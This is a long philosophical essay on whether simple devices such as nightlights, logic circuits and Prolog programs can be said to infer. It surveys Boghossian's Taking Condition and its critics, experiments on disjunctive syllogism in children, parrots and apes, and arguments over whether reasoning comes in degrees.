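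The broad side can use Carroll's regress to defend the gate. The regress shows that even a logician's reasoning must end in steps that no further premise licenses, and the gate takes such a step when it receives two 1s and outputs a 1. But the gloomy man's thoughts also follow one another without a licensing premise, so the lack of one isn't enough to make a step an inference.

Boghossian concludes that taking the premises to support the conclusion is not itself a premise, but he also finds problems with treating it as a background belief. One is that children seem to reason without beliefs about premises and conclusions. In his example, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Boghossian also rejects the idea that Luke takes his premises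 to support his conclusion just because he would cite them if asked. What Luke would say is good evidence of his reasons, but it can't be what made him draw the conclusion.

### Following a rule and fitting it

Perhaps a thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion by following a rule of inference. To follow a rule, someone must act because of it, not just in a way that fits it. Suppose someone has a rule of answering every email at once. A colleague who answers an email at once out of boredom fits that rule without following it. The nightlight certainly fits the rule "if it is dark, turn on".

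Ludwig Wittgenstein, and Saul Kripke in a book about him, made it seem very hard to say what following a rule adds to merely conforming to it. Kripke argued that following a rule can't just be a disposition to do what it says, because a rule covers infinitely many cases and our dispositions are finite. For example, the 317-gate adder fits the rule "add the two numbers", but it also fits "add them if they have at most 64 binary digits, and otherwise answer 5". Nothing the circuit can do distinguishes the two rules. A person also can't add numbers beyond some length, yet we assume that she is following the ordinary rule. Boghossian adds that following the rule is supposed to explain her disposition, which it couldn't do if it were that disposition.

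Perhaps she instead consults a mental state that represents the rule. But to apply the email rule, she would then have to recognise that it covers all emails, notice that this is an email, and conclude that she must answer it, which is itself an inference. Wright (2013) explains in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"* that if every inference involves following a rule and following a rule always involves an inference, nobody could ever finish an inference. Making the process unconscious doesn't help, because the unconscious parts of the brain can't complete an infinite series either.

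In 2012 Boghossian concluded that we may have to accept rule-following as something we can't analyse, and that reasoning may be as hard to explain scientifically as consciousness. This weakens the case against machines, because if we can't say what following a rule consists of, we can't inspect a Prolog program and find that it is missing. The strict side could argue that the nightlight follows no rule because its wiring explains everything it does, but a complete account of someone's neurones might also explain everything they do without referring to a rule.

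Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, is more hopeful. He now thinks that people come to take premises as support through intuition, which is an impression that something is so and requires no inference. He also thinks that taking can guide a person without a further inference, as a tennis player's intention can. The player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right, and the intention controls his stroke directly.

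Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the tennis player does make an inference, but too fast for it to be conscious. The player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, believes that it is coming to his left, and so forms the intention to hit a backhand now. If Smithies is right, the regress returns. Even if Boghossian is right, he still has to explain why a tennis robot with the same two conditionals in its program isn't guided by them in the same way.

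In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris accepts the Taking Condition but doubts that the taking can be an intuition. In his example, Tom believes that spots on a face are a demon's mark and that anyone who has them will soon die. Tom sees spots on Bob's face and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are a sign of advanced disease, so Tom's impression that they support his conclusion is correct, but his conclusion still isn't justified. Valaris infers that taking, like belief, must be something that can be justified or unjustified. Boghossian can answer that only the most basic takings come from intuition, and that Tom's comes from his theory about demons.

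### Inference without taking

Wright thinks we should drop the Taking Condition. The regress stops only if some rational steps happen without the thinker taking them to be in order, and he sees no reason why inference can't be one of them. He suggests that someone infers a conclusion when she accepts the premises and comes to accept the conclusion for the reason that she accepts them.

He models inference on ordinary action. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge heads for the kitchen. Her desire and her belief are her reasons for going, but she doesn't have to think they are good reasons. By the same standard, Luke can infer that Drew is elsewhere without thinking that his premises support that conclusion.

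Wright admits that he has no account of what it is to act for a reason, and without one his proposal doesn't settle much about simple devices. People do say that darkness is the reason the lamp came on, but this doesn't show that the lamp acted for a reason, since they also say that frost is the reason a pipe burst. Wright also admits a difficulty with habitual fallacies. He thinks that someone who regularly believed "p" and "if p then q" but never concluded q wouldn't really have those beliefs, so taking sound basic steps is part of having beliefs at all. That can't explain what makes a habitual fallacy an inference.

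McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, find that none of the best arguments for the condition establishes it. One argument is that it would be absurd to conclude from your horoscope that you will pass a test while also judging that horoscopes don't support such conclusions. If the Taking Condition is true, this is absurd because you would be contradicting yourself. But McHugh and Way think a weaker condition is enough to explain the absurdity, namely that whoever infers must not take the premises to fail to support the conclusion. They compare the case to believing something while also believing that there is no reason to believe it. That is absurd too, but a belief can't require a further belief that there is reason for it, because then every belief would need infinitely many others.

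The weaker condition requires only that a reasoner not take its premises to fail to support its conclusion. It doesn't exclude the nightlight, which has no view about what supports what. McHugh and Way also distinguish taking something to be support from treating it as support. To treat darkness as support for turning on is to act in a way that would be appropriate if it were support, which doesn't require representing it as support. The nightlight arguably treats darkness as support in this sense.

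In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil argues that we need to explain why it is either impossible or seriously irrational to make an inference while judging that it is a bad one. This is puzzling because an inference is an act, and it isn't obvious how an act can contradict a judgment. He thinks this puzzle makes the Taking Condition attractive, and that Boghossian only replaces it with the same puzzle about following rules. If following a rule can't be analysed, Boghossian can't explain why it is irrational to follow a rule one thinks is wrong.

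Suppose a programmer stores the rule about lamps in Prolog, along with a fact that marks the rule as unreliable. Prolog will derive that the cellar lamp should be on and, if queried, will also confirm that the rule is unreliable. This combination is clearly possible for Prolog, and calling it irrational seems odd, because nothing in the program connects the two answers. The programmer could make the combination impossible by having the program reject any rule marked unreliable. Hlobil doesn't claim that his constraint defines inference, but a program that stops using a rule once it is marked unreliable is at least closer to a person than one that keeps using it.

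### Rules built into a mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, propose a middle position between Boghossian's and the broad one. They say that the step from one mental state to another is a "bare inferential transition" if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are representations made of parts, as sentences are.
2. A rule built into the system's architecture leads from one to the other because of how their parts are arranged.
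3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that inference needs thoughts with sentence-like structure, because a logical rule such as modus ponens applies to thoughts by their form, whatever they are about. The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" has a right way to divide it, into words and phrases, whereas a picture of a banana can be cut anywhere and each piece still shows part of the scene.

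A rule is built into a system if having a representation that fits the rule's "if" part causes the system to produce one that fits its "then" part, unless something interferes. The system doesn't need a sentence stating the rule, so Carroll's regress never starts. It also doesn't have to apply the rule perfectly, because memory lapses and blows to the head count as interference. So an accountant who sometimes forgets to carry can still have the rule for carrying, a case that was a problem for Lawrence and Maasch.

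On this view, the gloomy man is associating, not inferring. Inferences respond to evidence, so anyone who learned that bananas are really red, and that they had been the victim of an elaborate prank, would stop inferring that a banana is yellow. Associations weaken only when one thing keeps occurring without the other, so arguing with the gloomy man won't stop his second thought from following the first. In his argument by elimination, Boghossian overlooks this way of distinguishing the two cases.

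Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support their view with an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. Participants saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then "p" for a twentieth of a second, masked so that they weren't aware of it. This made q come to mind more readily. Flashing "q" instead did not have the same effect on p, although the conditional had mentioned both. A mere association between p and q should have made each bring the other to mind. People seem to apply modus ponens without noticing.

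Surprisingly, on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, the juror who goes from "the witness was in Leeds" to "the witness was not in Hull" makes an inference only if she also uses a stored thought that nobody can be in both cities at once. The form of the two sentences doesn't take her from one to the other. If she doesn't use the stored thought, they would say, she has an association, even if it feels like an inference. They accept that experiments could refute this prediction, because a step that doesn't use that thought should fade with the right conditioning.

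Prolog comes close to meeting their conditions. Its clauses have parts, and its procedure applies to them by their form. But it draws the conclusion about the cellar lamp only when someone asks, not when someone stores the facts that imply it. A programmer can easily write a Prolog program that works forwards and adds each conclusion as soon as its premises are in place. Its clauses may still not be mental representations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that the states in an inference have meaning, and critics of Prolog say that its clauses have only derived meaning.

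A gate fails more clearly, because the high voltage on the motion nightlight's "dark" wire has no parts that correspond to words, and the output doesn't contain the two inputs in the way that the sentence "it is dark and something is moving" contains two shorter sentences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also imagine a system with a built-in routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". They deny that this routine applies a logical rule, because it works only for rain and streets. The link from darkness and movement to the lamp is just as specific. So is a hard-wired step from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's theorem, so their account can exclude that step too, without requiring a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion.

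Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think an inference can include taking the premises to support the conclusion, but doesn't have to. They call a transition "rich" when the thinker is disposed to endorse it by thinking "p, therefore q". A radical logician might reject modus ponens while her mind goes on using it. She would make the same bare transitions as everyone else without being disposed to endorse them. They count these transitions as inferences too.

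### Grades of inference and responsibility

Boghossian's 2018 paper sorts human inferences into four grades.

| Grade | Example | What the thinker is aware of |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | working out a proof | the premises, that they support the conclusion, and the principle by which they do |
| 1.75 | accepting an argument that seems right | the same, except for the principle |
| 1.5 | concluding from last night's rain that the streets are wet | only the premise and the conclusion |
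| 1.25 | Luke's conclusion in hide-and-seek | the same as in grade 1.5, but he may be too young to think about support |

The woman who thinks about wet streets doesn't notice taking her premises to support her conclusion. Boghossian replies that she does so tacitly. People learn to unlock a phone by following instructions and later do it with their minds on something else, but he thinks the instructions still guide them, since they try to recall the steps if the phone doesn't unlock. This is plausible for phones, but most people never learned modus ponens from instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that they had a view about support to begin with. And if people can take premises to support a conclusion without noticing, the strict side needs evidence other than a lack of awareness to show that a machine doesn't.

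Boghossian counts something as an inference only if we can hold the thinker responsible for it. In an inference, the thinker bases the conclusion on the premises, and this basis can be good or bad. Digestion can also be good or bad, but nobody is to blame for digesting badly. He excludes machines because, when their "inferences" go wrong, we blame at most the people who designed, built or used them.

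Smithies thinks this argument would wrongly rule out inference in toddlers. We don't blame toddlers for what they do, but they still do things for reasons. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to know who is home, and it is hard to see how she could know without inferring it. If she can infer without being responsible, then a machine's lack of responsibility doesn't show that it can't infer.

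It is also unclear how much control people have over their inferences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it hard to imagine someone attending to "p" and "if p then q" without distraction and deciding not to draw the conclusion. The philosopher Mark Richard suggests that the conclusion simply comes to mind, and that people are responsible because they can then accept it, reject a premise, or check the step. On this view, a reasoner is like a quality-control manager, who is responsible for defective products without having made them. Boghossian objects that checking a step is explicit reasoning, so not all reasoning can work this way. Richard's view could still be true of most reasoning, and it fits Harman's point that an unwelcome conclusion may be a reason to give up a premise.

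Boghossian is happy for psychologists to use the word "inference" for processes that involve no taking, as long as they still distinguish the processes people are responsible for. Someone on the broad side could agree and still say that the nightlight infers in the psychologists' sense. They would then have to find out whether psychologists would apply the word to anything so simple.

### What a person does and what a brain does

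Psychologists' use of "inference" to describe perception goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who wrote in the 1860s that seeing involves unconscious conclusions. Boghossian replies that people aren't responsible for the wiring that makes two equal lines look unequal in the Müller-Lyer illusion, only for believing that the lines are unequal after learning about the illusion.

In a 2025 blog post, *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, Laukaityte and Colombo side with the psychologists. They define inference as a step from some representations to another that we can evaluate as more or less rational, given what matters to the organism. Such steps require neither language nor consciousness, so parts of brains can make them, and perhaps some artificial systems can too. In their view, how rational a step is depends partly on how fast it is, how few resources it uses, and how well it serves the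 organism's goals.

In a comment on the post, Paul Bello objects that deliberate reasoning is more flexible than what parts of the brain do, and that people manipulate premises deliberately, whereas the results of other processes just come to mind. He thinks the two may involve different powers, and that placing them on a single scale would hide this. Another commenter worries that if every step from input to output counts as inference, nothing will distinguish inference from causation. Laukaityte and Colombo can reply that their account also requires representations. Someone arguing that a thermostat qualifies would have to show that it has representations, and that its owner's comfort counts as something that matters to an organism.

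The contrast between a person and parts of her brain is clear enough when her eyes mislead her and she corrects for it, but it is harder to apply to simple devices. The motion nightlight has gates but nothing that could overrule them, so it has no second level at which it might reason. In a Prolog program that checks its own clauses, one process overrules another. But calling the checking process "the reasoner" and the rest "mere parts" would assume an answer to the question the strict and broad sides disagree about.

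### Awareness of one's grounds

Boghossian requires that reasoners be aware, or be able to become aware, of why they move from some beliefs to others. Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that people often can't. While you wait at the post office, it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and how she handles the parcels, but you couldn't say so. In another example, someone who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and decides that the pizza is yucky. Without knowing it, she is responding to the salt, the grease, the moral arguments against eating meat, and the fact that a person she dislikes loves pepperoni.

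Siegel counts both as inferences because the conclusions are better or worse depending on what they rest on. Disliking a person is a poor reason to think badly of a pizza, and the grease may be a better one. Valaris denies that a very similar case, judging someone's emotions from their face, is an inference, because we can't tell how we do it. He thinks misreading a face is more like an illusion than bad reasoning. Siegel's examples seem to fall between illusion and bad reasoning. We would probably not call someone careless for misjudging the clerk, but we might well criticise someone for rejecting food because of who likes it, even if they hadn't realised this was why.

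Being aware of one's grounds also differs from being conscious of making an inference. Smithies imagines that you go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast, and wake up knowing that she will. You drew the conclusion without conscious thought, but if someone asks how you know, you can recall the forecast and your friend's dislike of rain. He thinks you need only be able to bring the premises to mind, and that requiring you to do so while inferring would rule out far too much of what people know. Nes, in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, draws a related distinction between making an inference consciously and being explicitly aware of making it.

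A Prolog program can report its grounds if a programmer has it record each clause it uses. Along with the answer "cellar", it would then list the rule, the darkness and the movement. The list would be complete and accurate, and the pizza-eater could not give one like it. If being aware of one's grounds only means being able to report them and to change the conclusion when one of them turns out to be false, a program can be aware of its grounds without being conscious. But Smithies suggests that a representation belongs to a person, and not just to some part of her, only if she can become conscious of what it represents. By that standard, being able to list the clauses does not make the program aware of its grounds unless it could be conscious of them.

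## Telling inference from a simple rule in animals and children

Chrysippus's dog sniffed two of three paths, found no scent, and took the third without sniffing it. The dog seems to have made an inference, which Rowlands writes out in *Animals Are More Rational Than You Think*: either A or B or C; not A; not B; therefore C. Logicians call the two-option version disjunctive syllogism.

A dog could do the same out of habit, by running on after any two failed sniffs. A state machine that counts failures up to two would behave the same way. The habit could be told apart from inference only where four paths met, because the dog would take the third without checking the fourth.

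*Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which dogs and five-year-olds watched a man carry a toy behind three screens and come out with empty hands. He hadn't left the toy behind any of them. Anyone who finds nothing behind two screens and infers that the toy must be behind the third should hurry to it. The children sped up, but the dogs slowed down, as if they were losing interest.

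Chimpanzees did little better with three tubes, one of which held a treat. After finding two tubes empty, they chose the third without looking inside in about 14% of cases. After finding only one empty, when they couldn't yet know where the treat was, they chose without looking further almost as often, in 12.5% of cases. These results give no sign that the chimpanzees inferred where the treat was, but they don't rule it out, since a person who has worked out that her keys are in the third pocket may still feel for them.

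### Two cups

In the most common test, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a screen, removes the screen, shows that one cup is empty, and lets the subject choose. *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes* (Call, 2004) reports results from this test with 12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos. As a group, the apes chose the cup with the food after seeing only the empty one. They also did so when the experimenter merely shook the empty cup and it made no sound.

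An animal or child can pass the visual version every time by following the rule "avoid the cup you have just seen empty". Following it doesn't require thinking that the food is in the other cup, or that there is any food. An engineer could build the rule from two sensors, each of which turns on when someone shows that its cup is empty, and two NOT gates that let an arm reach only for a cup whose sensor is off. This device would do better than the 23-month-olds in Mody and Carey's (2016) *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, who chose the correct bucket 78.5% of the time.

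Mody and Carey also describe a possibility between the rule and the full inference. A child might think "maybe the sticker is in A" and "maybe the sticker is in B" without connecting the two thoughts. When the child sees that A is empty, they drop the first thought and keep the second unchanged. They then look in B because the sticker might be there, without concluding that it must be.

Apes seem to use more than the rule of avoiding the empty cup. In *Inferences by exclusion in the great apes* (2006), they had to work out which container was empty from the item the experimenter had removed. Some apes reliably pass this kind of test, although they never see an empty cup before choosing. *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes' responses* (2022) found that their choices depended on where they expected the food to be. But an ape could also have expectations if it thought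 that the food might be in one cup and might be in the other, without connecting the two possibilities.

### Four cups

Mody and Carey designed a harder task to separate these explanations. One experimenter hid a sticker in one of two cups on the left (A and B) and another in one of two cups on the right (C and D). A second experimenter, competing with the child, then picked a cup that turned out to be empty. The child chose next, and the round ended as soon as anyone found a sticker, so the child had reason to choose well the first time.

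If cup A is empty, the sticker on the left must be in B, and the other sticker is equally likely to be in C or D.

| How the child chooses | How often the child picks B |
|---|---|
| avoids A and picks any other cup | one time in three |
| thinks "maybe B, maybe C, maybe D" | one time in three |
| guesses one cup on each side, corrects the wrong guess, then picks either | one time in two |
| infers that the sticker must be in B | every time, apart from slips |

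The third row gives a later proposal by Leahy and Carey, which Jones and Call (2025) discuss in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*. Leahy and Carey propose that young children and animals imagine one possibility and treat it as fact. A child who had guessed A would switch to B, but would be no more sure of B than of a guess among the cups on the right.

Mody and Carey tested 96 children, 24 in each age group. They first gave the children practice rounds with three cups, one of which stood alone on one side and so certainly held a sticker.

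| Age | Chose the certain cup of three | Chose the certain cup of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

The youngest children almost never chose the empty cup, but they spread their choices about evenly over the other three, as the avoidance rule predicts. They may have been unable to make the inference, or they may have lost track of four cups and two stickers. From the age of three, children chose the certain cup more often than chance. They did about as well as in the practice trials, so having to infer which cup was certain does not seem to have made the task harder.

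Mody and Carey take this as a sign of deduction. But a child could also choose correctly by adjusting probabilities, as the philosopher Michael Rescorla has suggested for Chrysippus's dog. Each cup starts with a probability of ½. When A turns out to be empty, the probability for B rises to 1, which is the chance that the sticker is in B and not in A (½) divided by the chance that it is not in A (½). C and D stay at ½. A child who does this picks B every time, just like a child who uses "or" and "not".

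### Parrots, baboons and apes

Griffin, a grey parrot, can name colours and shapes in English but knows no word for "or" or "not". Pepperberg and colleagues gave him three rounds of 16 trials with nuts hidden among four cups. He chose the cup certain to hold a nut 15, 13 and 15 times, or 90% overall. He did better than the five-year-olds, so the task doesn't require words for "or" and "not".

But Griffin might have learned a different rule, which was to take the cup next to the empty one. He had already had about 60 trials at the task, and did badly in them because of an injured foot and a preference for certain colours. In all of those trials, the cup next to the empty one held a nut.

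To check, the experimenters mixed in eight trials in which they put a nut on only one side and then showed him an empty cup on the other. If he had followed the neighbour rule, he would have chosen the second empty cup on that side, but he never did. He chose a cup on the side with the nut six times and the cup he had just seen empty twice.

In another eight trials they hid a nut on one side and a Skittle, which he likes better, on the other. They then showed him an empty cup on the nut's side, which left him with a certain nut or a half chance of the sweet. He gambled five times. (The experimenters had secretly put sweets in both cups on two of these trials, to keep him interested.)

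Three more grey parrots, Athena, Pepper and Franco, have since passed the three-cup and four-cup tasks at least as well as five-year-olds, according to Lafeber's *Replication In The Lab*, which describes work published in 2025. All three had already passed the two-cup task, so they aren't a random sample of parrots, but Griffin is evidently not the only parrot that can pass the harder tasks.

The results for monkeys and apes are less clear. Ferrigno and colleagues (2021), whose work Jones and Call review, tested nine olive baboons, of which four passed the preliminary tests. These four chose two cups, one after the other, from two pairs that each had food in one cup. If the first cup was empty, they should have chosen its partner next, and if it held food, they should have switched to the other pair. As a group, they chose the partner of an empty cup more often than chance, and three did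 so individually. But after finding food, those three switched pairs no more often than chance. They had apparently grasped that at least one cup in each pair held food, but not that only one did.

Jones and Call gave similar tasks to 19 great apes. When the apes made both choices themselves, a five-year-old orangutan did very well, switching pairs after 90% of the first choices that found food and only 8% of those that didn't. The rule "switch if you win, stay if you lose" would produce the same pattern. So in a second experiment Jones and Call sometimes put both pieces of food in the same pair, which reversed the right answer. With these trials mixed in, the nine apes that had shown some success no longer succeeded, even on the ordinary trials. Jones and Call conclude that the apes couldn't apply the inference flexibly in this setting, though they suspect the mixture overloaded the apes.

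Failing a harder task doesn't prove that an animal can't deduce. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, discusses 16 chimpanzees that chose correctly in 95% of two-cup trials, but with three cups picked the one certain to hold a reward only 51% of the time. The experimenters took the three-cup result as a reason to doubt that the chimpanzees had used logic in the two-cup task. Melis replies that beginners who fail a university logic quiz can still make simple deductions, and that the three-cup task, unlike the two-cup task, requires comparing chances. This is a good defence of the chimpanzees, but two NOT gates could still match their score on the two-cup task.

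### A circuit for four cups

A circuit can also pass the four-cup task, and it needn't be larger. Suppose each cup again has a sensor that turns on when someone shows that the cup is empty. An engineer runs a wire from A's sensor to an arm that reaches for B, and another from B's sensor to an arm that reaches for A, then does the same for C and D. This device, with four wires and no gates, picks the certain cup every time, which neither Griffin nor any age group did.

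The four wires would fail if only one side had a nut. But the engineer could add a dozen gates and one bit of memory for each side to record whether a nut went there. The device would then choose the cup next to the empty one if that side had a nut, and otherwise a cup on the other side. The engineer could make this kind of repair for any finite set of tests, because different processes can produce the same outputs.

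Passing a test therefore never proves that an animal made an inference, but it is evidence against every rule that would have failed. The experimenter can then ask how likely the remaining rules are. Nobody designed Griffin for tasks with nuts and cups, so any rule that suited those tasks would have had to come from evolution or experience.

### New problems

Experimenters look for transfer, meaning success on a new kind of problem without further training, because a rule learned from one problem should fail on another unless the two share the feature it depends on. Melis notes that comparative psychologists treat gradual improvement as a sign of learned association and success on the first trials as a sign of inference.

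Mody also tested children with a machine that lit up for some blocks. The children saw it light up for blocks A and B together, then for C and D together, and then saw that A alone did nothing. When asked to make the machine go, children aged three to five favoured B, while 2½-year-olds chose about equally among B, C and D. This is the same pattern as with the cups, although nothing is hidden and no place is empty. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* tests apes on a task even less like the cups, in which they must work out whether a hidden breadstick is intact or broken.

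A rule about cups can't explain success with blocks, but the rule "take the partner of whatever failed" could explain both. If we widen that rule to cover any two alternatives, it becomes "one or the other; not this one; so the other", which is disjunctive syllogism. An animal that followed it everywhere would be following a simple rule that is also a rule of inference. Transfer from cups to blocks therefore answers the objection that the animal has only a trick for cups, but not the objection that applying a logical rule, however widely, is not yet reasoning.

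Prolog can apply such a rule widely as well:

```
must_be(Y) :- one_of(X, Y), ruled_out(X).
one_of(cup_a, cup_b).
ruled_out(cup_a).
```

The query `must_be(Which)` returns `cup_b`, and the first line would work just as well for blocks or paths. But a programmer has to store the fact that the food is in one of two cups, which Griffin had to work out by watching two people's hands go behind a screen. Testing transfer in an animal shows whether it can recognise a new situation as a choice between alternatives, as well as whether it can eliminate one, which is all the Prolog program does.

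Even that may not require anything like a sentence with "or" in it. *A Continuity in Logical Development* notes that a toddler could represent the alternatives as a list of possible situations, only one of which is real. Pepperberg and colleagues suggest that Griffin may have pictured the two sides separately and crossed out a cup when he saw it was empty. They offer this as a simpler explanation than logical reasoning, but Jevons's logic piano also works by crossing out possibilities. Mody and Carey would count even the avoidance rule as reasoning, provided that the child represents its surroundings and arrives at new information.

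Some philosophers set a much stricter standard for reasoning. José Luis Bermúdez argues that to reason logically, an animal would have to understand how one thought bears on the truth of another, and that animals can't think about thoughts. Rowlands answers that the animal only has to think about the food, which is in one of two cups and isn't in the first. Children make such inferences long before anyone teaches them about the relations between thoughts.

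We can't tell directly from an animal's choices between cups whether it also meets the Taking Condition. Melis proposes that a feeling that the step is right could be enough to meet it, without any thought about premises. As evidence that animals have feelings of this general kind, he cites experiments in which they sort patterns as dense or sparse. They are penalized for mistakes but can skip a trial, and they tend to skip the borderline patterns. An engineer could build a sorting machine that also skips patterns whose density is close to the dividing line.

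## A matter of degree or a dividing line

Toddlers, parrots and apes pass some tests of inference and fail others, so it is natural to think that reasoning comes in degrees. Perhaps a nightlight can reason to a very small degree. The broad side can argue for this by imagining an engineer who starts with the plain nightlight and adds one gate at a time.

1. After enough additions, the nightlight has become a computer.
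2. A single gate never makes the difference between reasoning to some degree and not reasoning at all.
3. So either everything in the series reasons to some degree, or nothing in it does.
4. The computer at the end, with the right program, reasons.
5. So the nightlight reasons to some degree.

Someone who thinks no computer reasons will reject step 4. But the broad side can apply the same argument to a brain that grows one neurone at a time, and hardly anyone denies that people reason.

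The argument has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains aren't a heap either. The paradox also works in reverse, because if a million grains are a heap, and removing one never makes a difference, then a single grain is a heap. The argument about gates can be reversed too. Someone who starts from the claim that a nightlight doesn't reason can use step 2 to conclude that no computer does, so step 2 alone doesn't favor the broad side.

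Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the heap argument. Some think a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can know, while others think there is no such number. Few conclude that one grain is a heap, or that heaps don't exist. A vague border leaves clear cases on both sides, so even if reasoning has no exact starting point, the nightlight could still be a clear case of something that doesn't reason.

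Step 2 is also less plausible for gates than for grains. Suppose the engineer puts an OR gate between the nightlight's NOT gate and its lamp, and connects the OR gate's output back to its own second input. The lamp comes on the first time the room gets dark, then stays on even at noon because the OR gate's output keeps its second input on. Adding that one gate has given the circuit a memory. If reasoning requires memory, step 2 is false. Most added gates change far less, but the argument needs step 2 to hold for every one.

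### Three claims about a spectrum

People who call reasoning a spectrum may be making any of three claims:

- Reasoning comes in degrees.
- The scale reaches all the way down to switches.
- No useful line separates what reasons from what doesn't.

The results with children and parrots support the claim that reasoning comes in degrees, but that claim doesn't imply either of the other two. An ability can come in degrees and still be completely absent from some things, as fluency in French is from a wall switch. Boghossian sorts inferences into four grades and still excludes every machine, while Peirce's grades of control start from complete blindness.

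A scale of reasoning can also start at devices much more complex than the nightlight without a noticeable jump. Suppose a device's degree of reasoning stays at zero for the first thousand gates and then rises by a millionth with each further gate. Gate 1,001 takes the device from no reasoning to some, but the change is too small to notice.

A dividing line can be useful even when a property comes in degrees, as speed limits are for speed. This is true even if everything falls somewhere on the scale. Every object has a temperature, but doctors still find it useful to say that a patient at 39 degrees Celsius has a fever, unlike one at 37.

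### Dennett's "sorta"

In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett credits Darwin and Turing with the same discovery, "competence without comprehension". Evolution produces efficient organisms without understanding what it is doing. Before Turing, computers were people, who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realised that a machine could do the same work by following mechanical steps, without knowing what arithmetic is.

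This raises the question of how anything made of such steps could comprehend. Dennett's answer, quoted in the blog post *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2013), is what he calls the "sorta operator". The first mammals came after a long line of sorta mammals, and the first dogs after a line of sorta dogs, and he thinks comprehension arrives just as gradually. Big Think quotes him as saying there is "no principled line above which true comprehension is to be found", even among people. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett puts himself on the same scale.

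This view is attractive because nobody has to find the moment when understanding appeared. No mammal had a mother who was plainly not a mammal, and children come to understand what a doctor is gradually. A defender of the nightlight could say that it sorta reasons, that the motion nightlight sorta reasons a bit more, and so on for more complex systems.

But Dennett's own examples don't support applying "sorta" to even the simplest systems. He uses Darwin's gradualism to explain how apes and apples came to differ so much. Apes and apple trees have a common ancestor, so an unbroken chain of parents and offspring connects them, and each generation closely resembles the next. Yet an apple isn't even "sorta" an ape. Gradual change along a chain shows that a property can fade out without a sharp boundary, but not that both ends have the property to some degree.

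The blogger who quotes Dennett objects on engineering grounds that a circuit does what its designers specified, "nothing more, nothing less". That is true of the nightlight, which fully turns on in the dark rather than sorta turning on. Dennett could reply that a device can fully do one thing and in doing so sorta do another, as a child who perfectly recites a sentence may only sorta understand it. He would still have to explain what the nightlight does that resembles understanding at all. He can't get that explanation from the need to explain minds by their parts, since the parts of a multiplier don't have to multiply a little.

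### Levin's scale from clocks to people

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the biologist Michael Levin (2022) proposes using experiments to rank systems by "persuadability", roughly how sophisticated a method one can use to change what they do. He marks four points on the scale. The examples in the last column are not his.

| System | How to change its behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
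| mechanical clocks | rewire or rebuild them | the nightlights |
| simple circuits with a set point | change the setting | the thermostat |
| animals | train them with signals, rewards and punishments | Griffin the parrot |
| people | give them a good argument | the juror |

To make a nightlight come on in the light, someone has to remove its NOT gate. To make a house warmer, its owner only has to turn the thermostat's dial, without needing to know whether a metal strip or a chip is behind it. Training requires even less of the trainer. Experimenters have taught pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, though nobody could do this by controlling the birds' neurones one by one.

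The Prolog program is hard to place on Levin's scale. Its owner can change its conclusion by storing the fact that a sock covers the sensor, which looks like telling it something. But the program accepts any clause without assessing it, and Levin reserves the top of the scale for systems that comprehend arguments and are "not merely triggered by signals".

Levin denies that there is any line between true cognition and "just physics". He argues that no creature without true preferences ever had offspring with them, and that engineers can now build hybrids of living cells and machinery in any proportion. Nobody can say whether a robot starts to think when 5% of it is human brain cells, or 50%. This is like the problem of saying how many grains make a heap. It is a good argument against a sharp line, but it gives no reason to doubt the clear cases.

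Levin's test does little to support the broad view of reasoning in the case of the nightlight. Levin places a system on a scale according to which way of treating it gives the best prediction and control. Nobody says that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because thermodynamics already explains everything the flask does. Levin also warns against going too far up the scale and "attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats". By this test, someone who says that the nightlight reasons from darkness to turning on would have to predict its behavior better, or repair it faster, than someone who knows about the NOT gate.

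Levin's scale also measures agency more than reasoning. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls it a continuum of agency, and a later paper, *Mind Everywhere*, matches it to a "spectrum of intelligence". Levin mentions being moved by rational argument only at the human end. So someone could accept the whole scale, clocks included, and still hold that reasoning begins near the top.

### A gap between people and other animals

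Darwin wrote in 1871 that human minds differ from those of other animals in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that he was wrong. They accept the continuity between the bodies and brains of people and apes, but think it hides "an equally profound discontinuity" between their minds.

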